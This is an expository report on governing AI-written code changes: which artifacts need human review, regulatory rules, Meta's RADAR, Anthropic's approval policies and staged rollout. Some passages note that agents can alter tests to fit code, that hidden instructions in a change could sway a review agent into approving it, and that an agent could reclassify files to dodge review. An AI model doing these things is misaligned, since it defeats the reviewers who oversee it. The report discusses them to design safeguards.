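Passing tests are weaker evidence for security-sensitive code, such as login, permissions and payments, because attackers look for inputs that nobody thought to test, and a leak of card numbers can't be undone. OWASP also treats build scripts, CI configuration and deployment files as security-critical because they run automatically with high privileges. It includes the instruction files that steer later agent sessions too. Agents often change files unrelated to the task, and reviewers who concentrate on the requested change overlook these edits. OWASP calls this the most common review failure in agentic coding, though it gives no figures. If the refund fix also edits a deployment script, whoever owns that script should see the edit.

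A data migration changes stored data to fit new code. Suppose the refund fix needs a new field on each order for the amount already refunded, and a migration fills it in from old records. If the migration counts cancelled refunds as paid, the service will underpay customers from then on, and reverting the code won't correct the field. The payment provider's records are a good independent check, since the totals should match. An agent can write both the migration and the comparison. A person should confirm that the backup restores, look at the migration's result on a copy of the data, and decide when to run the migration on the live system.

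Approving a change means accepting its remaining risk. A machine can supply evidence for that decision, but only a person or an organisation bears the consequences if the risk was too high. The decision to release also depends on facts that aren't in the diff, such as whether support staff are ready and who will be available to roll the change back on a Friday evening. A team can automate releases as long as a person has set the conditions and can stop a release.

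Amazon reportedly responded to a run of outages by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week in March 2026, including one that blocked checkout and account access for six hours. Rogelberg (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon held a mandatory meeting about the outages, some of which followed the use of AI coding tools. A briefing described a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes".

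Amazon gave a different account of the cause. According to Wharton, the company said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that the root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty AI-generated code. If so, a senior engineer reviewing the code might have found nothing wrong with it. The reported rule is evidence of what a large company chose to do under pressure, but not that senior sign-off prevents outages. It also adds work for senior engineers, who are already the hardest to find.

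Learning is easy to overlook when deciding what a person must own, because its loss takes so long to appear. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, half of the developers who answered the question said that review had become less useful for learning new coding approaches, and 28% disagreed. Developers still valued review for maintaining their understanding of the codebase, which somebody needs after the merge. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that when an agent's session ends, there is no colleague left to ask about the change. If the billing team's two experts stop reading refund changes, there may eventually be nobody who can judge an emergency repair.

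The table applies the four questions to an ordinary business system. The last column is a judgement based on the answers, and a team with different risks may reasonably disagree with parts of it.

| Artifact | Independent machine check | Cost of an error | Does a rule demand a person? | Who learns | What a person should do, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | None | High: everything built on it is wrong | Mostly in safety-critical work | Product manager | Decide it, because it involves a choice between interests |
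| Acceptance criteria | Partial: gaps and contradictions | High, but cheap to fix before work starts | Mostly in safety-critical work | Product manager and developers | Approve them first, because later checks rely on them |
| Architecture | Boundaries, once someone has set them | High and slow to appear | In some design reviews | Senior developers | Decide it, because reversal gets harder every month |
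| Code | Good, if the tests are independent | Usually low, by revert | In some industries and projects | Whoever maintains it | Own the result, and read a sample to keep up their knowledge |
| Tests | Partial: deletions and weaker checks | Hidden until a defect escapes | OWASP advises review | Developers | Approve changes to existing tests, because an agent can make them fit the code |
| Security-sensitive paths | Partial: known patterns | High, often irreversible | Often | Security and code owners | Read the change, because tests can't cover an inventive attacker |
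| Data migration | Good, where separate records exist | High, if the old data is gone | Under many change-control rules | Data owner and operators | Check a trial run and the backup, because a revert won't restore data |
| Approval | Evidence only | As high as the change it allows | Often | The approver | Accept the risk for each change, or set the rule that does |
| Release | Health checks and automatic rollback | Depends on how many users it reaches | Often in regulated work | Operators and support staff | Set the conditions and be able to stop it |

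### Rules that name a person

Few of the relevant rules require a second person to read every change, so a team should look at exactly what each one asks. (Standards change between editions, and an auditor or regulator can confirm the current text.)

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard applies to organisations that handle card data. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, requires them to review their custom software for vulnerabilities before release, and allows them to automate the review. If a person reviews the code, that person must know secure coding and must not be its author, and management must approve the result. Changes to live systems also need documented approval from an authorised party. A payments team could therefore let an agent review the code, but an authorised party would still have to approve the change to the live system.

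The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the United States to certify its financial reports, and management to assess the controls behind them. Companies usually meet these requirements partly by not letting the person who writes a change to a financial system deploy it. The Act doesn't mention code review, and the requirement for a second person comes from the company's own controls. A team that wants to use an agent instead therefore has to satisfy the company's auditors. Meta excludes financially regulated code from its automatic approvals.

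Since 2 February 2026, medical device makers in the United States have worked under a new quality regulation that adopts the international standard ISO 13485. The standard requires design reviews by people from the functions concerned and other specialists, a record of who took part, and approval of design changes before the company makes them. The previous regulation also required a reviewer with no direct responsibility for the stage under review. Both texts require design reviews at planned stages, but neither requires a second person on every pull request.

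Aviation is stricter. American and European regulators accept DO-178C as the standard for airborne software. For the most critical software, it requires someone other than the developer to carry out many of the checks. A tool can take that person's place, but if nobody checks its output, the company must first qualify it by producing evidence that it does the job reliably. A language model that gives different answers on the same code would probably be hard to qualify.

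Open-source projects mostly make the person who submits code responsible for it. The Linux kernel's rules require that person to review everything an agent generated and to sign for it, and a maintainer who passes the patch on adds a separate sign-off. Debian, which makes a widely used version of Linux, expects contributors to understand, review and test AI output before they submit it, and holds them responsible for it, under the *General Resolution* (2026) its members passed in August. The resolution encourages contributors to disclose AI use but doesn't require it. It also doesn't require a second reviewer, although Newman and colleagues list Debian among organisations that require human review of every pull request. Members preferred the resolution to "none of the above" by 281 votes to 126. A proposal to ban AI contributions needed a three-to-one majority and lost by 144 to 257.

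OWASP goes further, asking for a human owner for every AI-generated change and a developer's explicit approval before the merge. It doesn't accept an agent's approval as a substitute, because the approval is supposed to mean that the developer has reviewed and understood the change. OWASP's guidance is binding only if an employer or customer adopts it. Defra, the British environment department, has similar guidance for its own software. It calls for a second reviewer for security-critical paths and human approval before a model's output can merge code or write to a database.

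Contracts with tool vendors also allocate responsibility, but only between vendor and customer. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) compared 14 policy documents from nine AI coding tools. According to Farrag and Saber, it found that providers give users the rights to the output and make them responsible for its correctness, however much the agent did on its own. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the use of any suggestion, although its product can now evaluate suggestions and record an approval. GitHub's standard terms require users to review, test and validate output. Farrag and Saber found no such duty in three documents for GitHub's volume-licence customers, who may still have that duty under general law.

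### Monperrus's case against mandatory review

Monperrus accepts that somebody must answer for software but considers reading pull requests a poor way to ensure this. He argues that agents can serve every goal of review at lower cost. They can trace data through a whole program to find defects, enforce naming and documentation conventions, and write explanations and architectural summaries whenever a change merges. He also argues that requiring humans to review code written by agents is a dead end, because people approve plausible code that they can't properly check, and the review queue grows as fast as the agents write.

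The arrangement that Monperrus attacks is already common. *Agentic process evidence* cites Sundar Pichai's April 2026 statement that AI generates 75% of new code at Google and engineers approve it. The queue is also growing, and silent approvals rose at the company that doubled its output.

The first claim has weaker support. Monperrus presents no new data and relies partly on older studies of review comments. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues is better evidence of what agents can do, but the best agent still missed a fifth of the bugs that people had caught. Monperrus also describes agent reviews as deterministic, although a model's findings vary between reviews. As for knowledge, Monperrus concedes that teams may lose informal conversation and suggests replacing it with pair programming and mentoring, but these also take developers' time.

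Monperrus's argument about cost is harder to dismiss. In the earlier example, a review agent finds 60% of defects, and about 2.2% of the changes it passes are still defective. In the data from Yang and colleagues, people caught roughly a third of the bugs that the best agent missed. At that rate, a person would find about one defect per 140 changes, and at 15 minutes per change, each defect would take about 35 hours to find. The actual time could be quite different, because the one-third figure comes from a dataset built so that people had caught half the bugs. Spending 35 hours is well worth it to find a flaw that exposes card numbers, but not to find a misaligned button. The calculation therefore supports selective review much more than it supports reading every change or none.

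Monperrus suggests that a team could deal with shared blind spots by requiring several independent agents to agree, or by using specialised models for security. But mixing models brought little benefit in tests by Yang and colleagues, and requiring agreement will also delay more good changes. Someone could also hide instructions in a change to make the review agent approve it, and Monperrus acknowledges that no complete defence exists. That seems a good reason to have a person review contributions from outsiders.

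Monperrus answers the objection that agents can't judge architecture or ethics by arguing that pull requests are the wrong place to judge them. In this view, architecture belongs in design documents and dedicated reviews, and questions such as privacy belong in requirements and in monitoring after release. The argument is largely persuasive, but only if a team does that work, and it moves human judgement to other stages without reducing the need for it.

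Monperrus would still have people review risky, architectural and regulated changes, so the disagreement with OWASP is mainly about routine ones. The conclusion adds another exception for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. That exception could cover many changes, because a team usually can't tell in advance which ones depend on an unwritten requirement. In the refund example, nobody had written down what should happen with yen.

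Kamalı and colleagues take the opposite position on routine changes and give final merge authority only to human reviewers. They admit that this doesn't settle who is to blame. If a review agent writes a confident but wrong security report and a developer relies on it to approve the change, liability for a later breach is hard to determine.

### Factories without human review

StrongDM goes much further than Monperrus. Its AI team's charter says that people must not write or review code. Instead of review, the team uses scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish. It often stores them outside the codebase so that agents can't adjust the code to pass them. The team runs the software through thousands of scenarios an hour against imitations of services such as Slack and Okta, and a language model judges the results. McCarthy uses "satisfaction" to mean the share of runs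 that would probably satisfy the user.

Scenarios like these are more independent than tests the author agent wrote, and other teams could use them without giving up review. If 990 of 1,000 simulated returns end in the right refund, satisfaction is 99%, but someone still has to own the decision about whether ten wrong refunds are acceptable. McCarthy gives no figures for defects or incidents, so an outsider can't judge how well the factory works. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) notes that the team builds security infrastructure, and argues that its approach inverts how people assign responsibility for software in a way that regulation isn't ready for.

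*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a less absolute version at OpenAI, where a team of three engineers, later seven, had agents write about a million lines of code in five months, through roughly 1,500 pull requests. People may review the pull requests but don't have to, and agents often merge their own work. Lopopolo estimates that the project took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

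The people on that team kept several of the decisions in the table. They choose the work, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check the outcome. They also imposed a strict architecture early on and enforced it with custom linters. Agents still copied poor patterns from one place to another, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote their principles into the repository and gave the cleaning to agents.

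The product was an internal beta with hundreds of users, so most errors were easy to correct. Lopopolo says that such light merge rules would be irresponsible where agents produce less code, and that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without similar investment. He adds that nobody yet knows how the architecture will hold up over years. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the experiment, concludes that good controls should direct human input to where it matters most and needn't aim to eliminate it. That is the safer lesson from OpenAI's results for a team with customers and an older codebase.

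### Whether ownership without reading is worth anything

A person can own code they haven't read, even if approval is supposed to mean understanding, as OWASP wants. A finance director, for example, signs accounts without checking each invoice, and relies on controls, samples and the power to demand corrections. The signature is useful because it gives the director a reason to keep those controls working, but if the director couldn't demand corrections, it would only determine who gets the blame.

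Farrag and Saber use researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the second situation, in which the nearest person is held responsible for a failure despite having had little control. A developer who must approve 40 agent changes a day and can't slow the queue is in roughly that position.

*Accountability in Code Review* (Alami, Jensen and Ernst, 2025) examines how AI review affects reviewers' and authors' sense of responsibility. It draws on interviews with 16 software engineers and on four focus groups, in which engineers reviewed code together for an hour and then spent an hour with a review by ChatGPT. In peer review, reviewers came to share responsibility with the author. One participant said that after approving a change, "I'm also on the line". When ChatGPT was the reviewer, participants felt that only the author was responsible, and one expected less accountability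 because nobody's reputation was at stake.

The study recorded how participants said they felt and did not measure how many defects they let through. It used ChatGPT as of early 2024, and the AI session always came second. Better AI reviews might earn more trust, but participants would still object that nobody can hold a model accountable. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) found a similar but less bleak change, in which engineers still felt answerable to their own professional standards. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) warns that understanding, accountability and trust may erode over the longer term.

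Engineers in these studies could still take pride in their own code and worry about their reputations. In a supervised pipeline the author is an agent, so those reasons to be careful are missing. If the reviewer is an agent too, nobody feels responsible for the change unless the team has named an owner. This is a fairly strong argument for naming one even when nobody reads the diff, although the research hasn't tested whether doing so reduces defects.

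Naming an owner for code is no substitute for reading and checking it. Farrag and Saber cite studies of three open-source projects by McIntosh and colleagues, in which components had more defects after release if their changes got little participation in review, including approvals without discussion. This is a correlation in human-written code, and the neglected components may have had more defects for other reasons, but it is a reason not to assume that code was carefully reviewed because a named person approved it.

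An owner can safely leave code unread only if they have another way to check its results. The product manager for billing can approve the expected refund amounts in advance, compare the daily totals with the payment provider's records, and switch off refunds if the totals stop matching. A change to the login system has no comparable total to check, so its owner has to read the code or find a colleague who can.

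## Deciding which changes may merge without a person

Before a team lets any change merge unread, it needs a written rule for which changes qualify. No person judges the change when it merges, so the rule can use only what software can establish: who or what wrote the change, which files it touches, how much it resembles earlier changes that caused incidents, and what the tests and the review agent reported. Meta has published an unusually detailed account of such a rule. Anthropic has described the rule its Claude Code team uses and now sells a tool for writing similar ones.

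### Who or what wrote the change

Over one year at Meta, lines of code per human-merged change grew by 105.9% and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Meta attributes more than 80% of that rise to coding agents. Reviewers fell behind, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's response, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which approves and merges some changes and sends the rest to people.

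RADAR first sorts changes by source, because a change from a well-tested script carries different risks from one that a person has just written. Some scripts, which Meta calls codemods, make the same edit across many files. Meta also has a coding agent, RACER, that follows runbooks, which are saved instructions for one kind of task, such as removing dead code or fixing linter warnings. RACER merged about 3,000 changes a week at the time of the study.

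| Source of the change | What someone vets in advance | Does the review agent read each change? | Usual risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script with fixed rules | The script itself | No | None |
| Script that uses a language model | The script's configuration | Yes | P20 |
| RACER runbook | The runbook and its record | Yes | P20, or P50 with a strong record |
| Person | The author's role and experience | Yes | P5 |

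(P20 means that only the 20% of changes with the lowest predicted risk qualify. Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds.)

A script with fixed rules always makes the same edit, so people can review the script once and skip its individual changes. A runbook's output varies, so each runbook must qualify on its record before its changes can merge without a person. Over the previous 60 days, it must have caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by people, and merged enough changes for those rates to be meaningful. RADAR will block a runbook with a history of reverts even if another runbook with a better record makes identical edits.

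Each runbook also has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes. The cap limits the damage from a fault that passes every check, since a runbook capped at ten can merge at most ten bad changes a day.

Human authors must have either an eligible job or more than ten changes in the past year. They must also be linked to an on-call rotation, the group that responds when the live system fails. Their changes face the strictest threshold, probably because a person's next change is harder to predict than that of a runbook, which does one narrow task and has a track record.

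### What never qualifies

Some changes go to human reviewers regardless of their score. RADAR excludes open-source code, code covered by Sarbanes-Oxley controls, and anything that already requires an additional review. For human authors, it also excludes unfinished changes, changes a reviewer has rejected, and changes that contain certain phrases or touch certain files. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that edit sensitive areas. It also blocks runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that an agent can't alter the test infrastructure without a person seeing it.

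A small team can copy this part of RADAR in an afternoon, because it needs no model and no history. The consultancy Atomic Object's *Here’s What I’m Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* describes a short rule. A person always reviews changes to the data model or to an API (the interface that other programs use), because these are the hardest to reverse. For other significant changes to the logic, the author decides whether to wait for a reviewer. Everyone is still notified of every pull request.

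Leaving the choice to the author is reasonable when the author is a colleague who knows which parts are delicate. In a supervised pipeline the author is an agent, so the person who assigned the task would have to choose, possibly without having read the change.

### The risk score

The changes that remain get a Diff Risk Score, which predicts how likely each one is to cause a production incident. According to Meta (2025), some teams used to freeze large parts of the code during sensitive periods such as the holiday shopping week, and the score let them merge low-risk changes during those periods. During one partner event in 2024, engineers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped, with minimal effect on the live system. Meta now uses its risk tools for at least 19 purposes.

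The score comes from a version of Meta's Llama language model that engineers trained further on the company's code changes. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues explain in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* that each training example pairs a change with a 1 if it led to trouble and a 0 if it didn't. For a new change, the model predicts the digit, and the probabilities it assigns to 0 and 1 determine the score.

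RADAR then ranks changes by score. Out of 1,000 changes, P5 admits the 50 with the lowest scores, P20 admits 200 and P50 admits 500. A percentile measures a change's risk only relative to other changes. If every change became twice as risky, half would still qualify at P50 once Meta recalculated the ranking. A team that uses percentiles therefore also needs to track the number of incidents.

Few teams have enough incidents to train a model like this, and a limit on the number of changed lines is a poor substitute. Kurup, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, tested predictors of risky changes at Amazon's Prime Video. They found that the structural complexity of the code was a much stronger predictor than the number of lines added or deleted, which was noisy. An author agent can also easily get around a line limit by splitting a large change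 into several small ones. For a team without a risk model, a list of sensitive files is probably safer than any formula based on size.

### The review agent and the delay before merging

A review agent then reads the change and identifies safe and risk signals. Safe signals include removing dead code, restructuring code without changing its behaviour, adding logging or tests, and editing comments. Risk signals include a bug, a security weakness, a possible slowdown, a large structural change, and code complex enough to need a lot of review. RADAR approves the change only if every part of it is in a safe category, there are no risk signals, and the agent rates its own confidence at least 8 out of 10.

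Most of the protection probably comes from the list of safe categories. A confidence rating of 8 doesn't mean that the agent is right 80% of the time. A team that copies this threshold should run the agent on a sample of old changes with known outcomes and compare how often it rates defective and sound changes 8 or higher. If the two rates are the same, the rating doesn't help identify safe changes.

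An approved change from a script or an agent waits for a set time before it merges, and a person can reject it during the wait. Human authors whose change passes can either wait for a reviewer or merge at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. If they merge at once, a stricter set of checks determines whether the later review is necessary.

A colleague who reviews a change after it merges still learns about it, but the review protects much less against defects. If the refund fix merged on Monday and the colleague noticed the yen problem on Wednesday, Japanese customers would have had two days of failed refunds. A delay before merging avoids this only if somebody reviews the change during the delay.

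### RADAR's results

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed have a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the production incident rate. Experts seem to have examined the incidents and thought human review would have caught none of them, though the footnote reporting this is loosely worded.

Adams and colleagues calculate both rates over all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't merge. People may have merged some of those later, but changes that never merged can't be reverted or cause incidents, so including them lowers both rates. In the worst case, none of the 38% merged, and the rates per merged change would be about 1.6 times as high. Reverts would then occur at about half the rate for other changes, and incidents at about a thirty-first.

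Adams and colleagues report that the median time to close a change is "over 330%" lower for RADAR's changes than for human-reviewed ones. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure must be a ratio. If human-reviewed changes take 330% longer, they take 4.3 times as long, and RADAR's time is about 77% lower. If they take 3.3 times as long, it is about 70% lower. The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower. However, RADAR handles the simpler changes, which would probably have closed faster anyway.

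Meta also loosened the risk threshold from P25 to P50. RADAR then approved 60.31% of eligible changes, but Adams and colleagues don't give the earlier rate, so the size of the gain is unknown. They write that safety didn't get worse, but their evidence is the same pair of ratios for all 535,290 changes. Those include merges from before the threshold was loosened, so a later rise in incidents might not show in the ratios.

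The incident rate for changes between P25 and P50, which RADAR would previously have sent to people, would settle the question. A team that widens its own rule should label the newly admitted changes so that it can count them separately.

### How much safety comes from sorting alone

RADAR picks changes that were already unlikely to cause incidents, and that alone can produce a very large difference in the incident figures. The figures therefore don't prove that a review agent can replace human reviewers on these changes.

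Adams and colleagues give an example of how well the risk score can sort changes: the riskiest 10% contain 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes, of which 100 cause an incident:

| Group | Changes | Changes that cause an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10% | 1,000 | 60 | 6.00% |
| Other 90% | 9,000 | 40 | 0.44% |

That 10% causes incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the other 90% (6.00 / 0.444), although no review agent has read any of the changes. If the company lets an agent approve the 9,000 changes in the safer group, and the agent approves them all without reading them, the company can still report that agent-approved changes cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the rate for the rest.

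The gap at Meta is 50 rather than 13.5, but the review agent didn't necessarily cause the difference. RADAR's thresholds are much stricter than in this example, its exclusions remove the most sensitive code, and many of its changes come from scripts and runbooks that do routine maintenance. Better sorting also makes the comparison group worse, because that group contains everything RADAR rejected. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that nobody assigned changes to RADAR at random, and they don't present the ratios as causal estimates.

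A company could measure what human review adds by randomly sending half of the changes that pass every check to a human reviewer. Incidents among such changes are so rare that only a company of Meta's size could expect a clear answer. A smaller team can test its review agent on old defects from the kinds of changes it plans to merge without human review.

RADAR is still good evidence for the more modest claim that a company can merge hundreds of thousands of carefully selected changes without waiting for a reviewer, and that very few of them will cause a serious failure. This is useful to know even if serious failures were rare mainly because of how the changes were selected.

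### Two, one or no approvers on the Claude Code team

Anthropic's Claude Code team instead uses a rule that sets how many people must approve each change. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) is the company's own account of the process, and Anthropic sells the review agent involved. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code.

| Stage | What happens | What can stop the change |
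|---|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Claude runs the tests, the build and the linter, and another agent reviews the diff in a fresh session | The author fixes problems first |
| Automated checks | CI, a search for bugs and a separate security review | A failed check or an open finding |
| Approval | A model judges the risk and requires no person, one or two | A missing approval |
| Merge queue | CI runs again on the latest main code with the change added | A failed check |
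| Release | Employees use the new version first, then some customers, then everyone | The team turns the feature off or reverts the change |

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved. That person can be the author, so the only person who looked at a change may be whoever asked for it. The team also wants no rise in reverts or incidents, because saving time on review does not help if people spend that time on repairs. It tracks approvals and comments per pull request, how long each pull request waits for a person, and the revert and incident rates.

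Some changes always need a person's approval. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) lists changes to billing, the program that updates customers' software, and CI files, and says an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The review agent stops after three rounds of review and asks the author to rethink, because one pull request had gone through more than 50 rounds overnight.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled and the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%. With exactly twice the merges and a 40% lower share, the number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). But the lower share is encouraging, since one would expect it to rise when a team merges faster and fewer people read the changes.

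Other changes may explain part of the fall in the reverted share. *When code review starts looking like test infrastructure* (claudenews, 2026) suggests that the team may have become better at choosing low-risk work for agents, or that gradual release hides some failures. If the team can switch off a faulty feature, it has less need to revert the code, so the reverted share falls even if the code is no better. The models may also have improved over the summer. As at Meta, nobody ran the old process alongside the new one for comparison.

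Paddo's own projects give some reason to keep billing on the list of exceptions. Claude's review passed a change that counted a refund twice after the payment company Stripe was slow to respond, and two models from other companies each found the bug. In 29 of 51 cases, another company's model found a serious bug in a change that Claude had already reviewed. These figures are a reason for caution, but they don't measure an error rate, because the cases cover only about ten changes, 12 of the 29 come from one pull request, and some of the bugs appeared after Claude's review.

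### Writing the rule down in Claude Ship

In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its review agent wouldn't approve pull requests because that was "still a human call". In November it released Claude Ship, a set of three agents. One of them, Claude Approvals, can approve pull requests, following a policy file that the team keeps in its repository. The design details below come mostly from Anthropic's documentation, and the product is too new for independent results.

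Each rule in the file names a set of paths, the number of people who must approve changes to them, and whether Claude may approve, only comment, or block the merge. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a rule can also depend on facts, such as the number of changed lines or who opened the pull request, or on a model's answer to a question such as how risky the change is. If several rules match a change, the strictest one applies. The policy can't read CI results, so CI has to remain a separate requirement in GitHub.

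The file forces a team to decide which changes may merge without a person, a question it may have left vague for years. It also creates new ways to get this wrong by accident. The author can count as one of the required people, so a rule that requires one person may let a change merge without anyone else reading it. A rule that lets Claude approve doesn't start a review, so Claude can approve a change that no person or agent has examined. If GitHub requires one approval, Claude's can meet that requirement.

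Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, criticises a starter policy in the documentation that lets a change merge with one person's approval, possibly the author's, once Claude's review passes. Approvals always requires a person to approve changes to the policy and a few other files, but not to the instruction files that guide coding agents or to the CI configuration. Mawer recommends that someone other than the author approve changes to code, dependencies, CI and agent instructions. He also recommends letting a model's judgement add reviewers but never remove them.

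The argument depends on how much harm each error does. Wrongly classifying a change as affecting login wastes a few minutes of a security engineer's time, but wrongly classifying one as routine may let a defect merge unread. The text submitted with a change can also influence the model's classification, and in a supervised pipeline an agent writes it. Meta's risk model is similarly exposed because its input includes the title, summary and test plan as well as the code.

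Meta and the Claude Code team both let models waive human review, and neither reports a major failure. Both also bar some changes from skipping review, release changes gradually and keep people on call. A team without all of these safeguards should start with Mawer's rule. The team can still automate merging for changes that are identified by simple facts, such as edits to documentation files.

The rule that decides which changes need human review also needs protection. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore*, a post by the small company Mirage Security, describes a two-level system in which low-risk changes need one approval from a person or an agent, and high-risk changes need approval from a person other than the author. Mirage classifies the script that assigns the levels as high-risk. Otherwise, an agent could reclassify a file as low-risk in one pull request and change it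 in the next without human review.

Teams can first try a policy in observe mode, in which Approvals reports what it would decide but approves nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* recommends starting this way in one repository and enforcing the policy once its decisions match the reviewers'. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, describes a correction to confusing documentation at Anthropic. The review agent found no blocking problems and the policy check passed, but a documentation reviewer also signed off before the change merged.

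Observe mode can have side effects. ryanvale (2026), in *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用*, warns that adding a policy file can stop automatic code reviews for changes whose files it covers, unless the matching rule names the review. GitHub also counts the observe-mode check's neutral result as a pass, so a team could get less review during its trial and see only green marks.

### Introducing a rule in stages

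**Observe only.** The team writes the rule and records its decision on every change for a month or two, while people review everything as before. The team learns most from changes that the rule would have merged but a reviewer sent back. Agreement with reviewers proves little if they approve nearly everything without comment, so someone who hasn't seen the rule's decisions should closely read a sample of the changes it would have merged. If a sample of 100 contains no defective changes, about 3% of the changes the rule would merge could still be defective. With a sample of 300, that figure falls to about 1%.

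**The first class of changes to merge without a person should be the narrowest.** Its changes should come from one source and be of one kind that can be defined by facts, and a revert should completely undo any mistake. A low daily cap and a delay of one working day give people time to notice a problem. A named person should own the rule, since nobody will approve the individual changes.

**The team should set limits before the first merge.** A fair baseline is the revert rate for the same kind of change when people reviewed it. Using the rate for all changes would repeat the sorting problem in RADAR's figures. If the baseline is 2%, the team should expect four reverts in 200 merges. Eight or more would happen by chance only about one time in twenty, so eight is a sensible point to stop. After a single production incident, the team should pause merging that kind of change without a person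 until someone has found the cause.

A count of reverts leaves out faults that nobody notices, so the team should also read perhaps one in ten automatic merges afterwards and count the defects it finds.

If a kind of change that merges without human review stays within its limits, the team can raise the cap or admit one more kind of change, but not both at once. If it exceeds a limit, people go back to reviewing every new change of that kind and also check the recent merges, which may contain the same fault. The team needs another period of observation after replacing the review agent's model, because a better model can still miss bugs that the old one caught.

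A team that merges ten dead-code removals a month needs 20 months to reach 200. A small team should therefore choose classes of change where a mistake would do little harm, regardless of how often it expects mistakes to happen.

### Four changes at the online shop

**The refund change** edits perhaps ten lines, passes every test, and might well get a high confidence rating from a review agent. Someone who knows billing still needs to review it, because it affects how much money customers receive and a revert won't correct refunds that have already gone out. The team can simply exclude the billing directory from automatic merging. The directory should stay excluded however good the agents' track record is, although its owner could let typo fixes in the documentation merge automatically.

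**Dead-code removal** is the best place to start. Suppose a new refund function has replaced the old one, and an agent proposes to delete the old one. The rule could require that the change contains only deletions, that static analysis finds no remaining use, that the live system's logs show no call in the past 30 days, and that CI passes. If the annual accounts call the function by a name stored in a configuration file, the analysis would miss the call, and so would the logs unless the accounts had run that month. But a revert restores the function in minutes, and the accountant can then run the report again.

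**A dependency update** replaces code from outside the company with a newer version. The diff may be a single line that changes a currency library from version 4.1.2 to 4.1.3, yet it can bring in thousands of lines that nobody on the team has seen. The new version might round differently, run more slowly or contain malicious code. Tests can catch the rounding change if they cover it, but they won't catch much else. At first, people should approve all of these updates. Later, the team might let minor updates to a short list of libraries merge without a person, once each new version has been public for a week or two and CI can test it without access to passwords. A person should still approve updates to libraries that handle payments or login.

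**A login change** can be even smaller. Suppose an agent extends how long customers stay logged in from one hour to 30 days, because an issue complained about frequent logins. The code is correct and every test passes, but anyone who steals a customer's laptop can now use the account for up to a month. This change needs more human attention than an ordinary one, and Meta has tested a way to provide it.

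Paraspatki and colleagues ran a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes with risk scores in the top 5%, in which they assigned an additional reviewer who knew the code. Authors who tried to merge without an expert's approval got a warning, which they could dismiss by giving a reason. They could also clear the risk signal by adding a way to switch the change off. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while review time rose by only 0.45%. The trial measured predicted risk, not incidents, and a change can score lower without being safer. But because assignment was random, the trial is better evidence about the effect of review than RADAR's comparison.

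| Change | First rule | What could widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund fix | A person who knows billing approves | Nothing for code |
| Dead-code removal | Merges after all checks and a day's delay, at most five a day | 200 merges within the limits, or a smaller number with every one read afterwards |
| Dependency update | Someone other than the author approves | A clean record for minor updates of listed libraries |
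| Login change | Two people approve, one of whom knows the login code, and the team can switch it off | Nothing |

When a change belongs to more than one row, the stricter rule applies. If an agent deletes an unused function from the login service, two people have to review the change under the login rule, even though it may be harmless. This takes them a few minutes, but it also means that they will review the 30-day login change even if an agent includes it in a pull request called "Remove dead code", because the rule depends on which files changed, not on the title.

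## Keeping human approval from becoming a formality

A rule that sends the login change to two people protects customers only if both read it. An approval doesn't show whether they did, so a team that relies on human approval needs another way to check.

### Why reviewers stop reading

Newman and colleagues give the fullest account of the pressure on reviewers. They studied a large multinational company where developers have wide access to AI. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom they chose for their heavy review load, then surveyed a random sample of developers in July and August 2026. The survey received 2,590 usable responses, a 9% response rate. Developers who had worked before AI-assisted coding also compared that period with the present, and about 280 to 320 people answered each comparison below.

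| Problem during review | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| No evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| A less thorough review than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| A description without the needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
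| Code that looked right but was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| An author who couldn't explain the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

In the survey, 62% of respondents said they had found it difficult to keep up with the volume of reviews over the previous six weeks, while 18% disagreed. Review left 56% feeling more mentally drained than it had before AI. Code authors also press for speed, and one interviewee said that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

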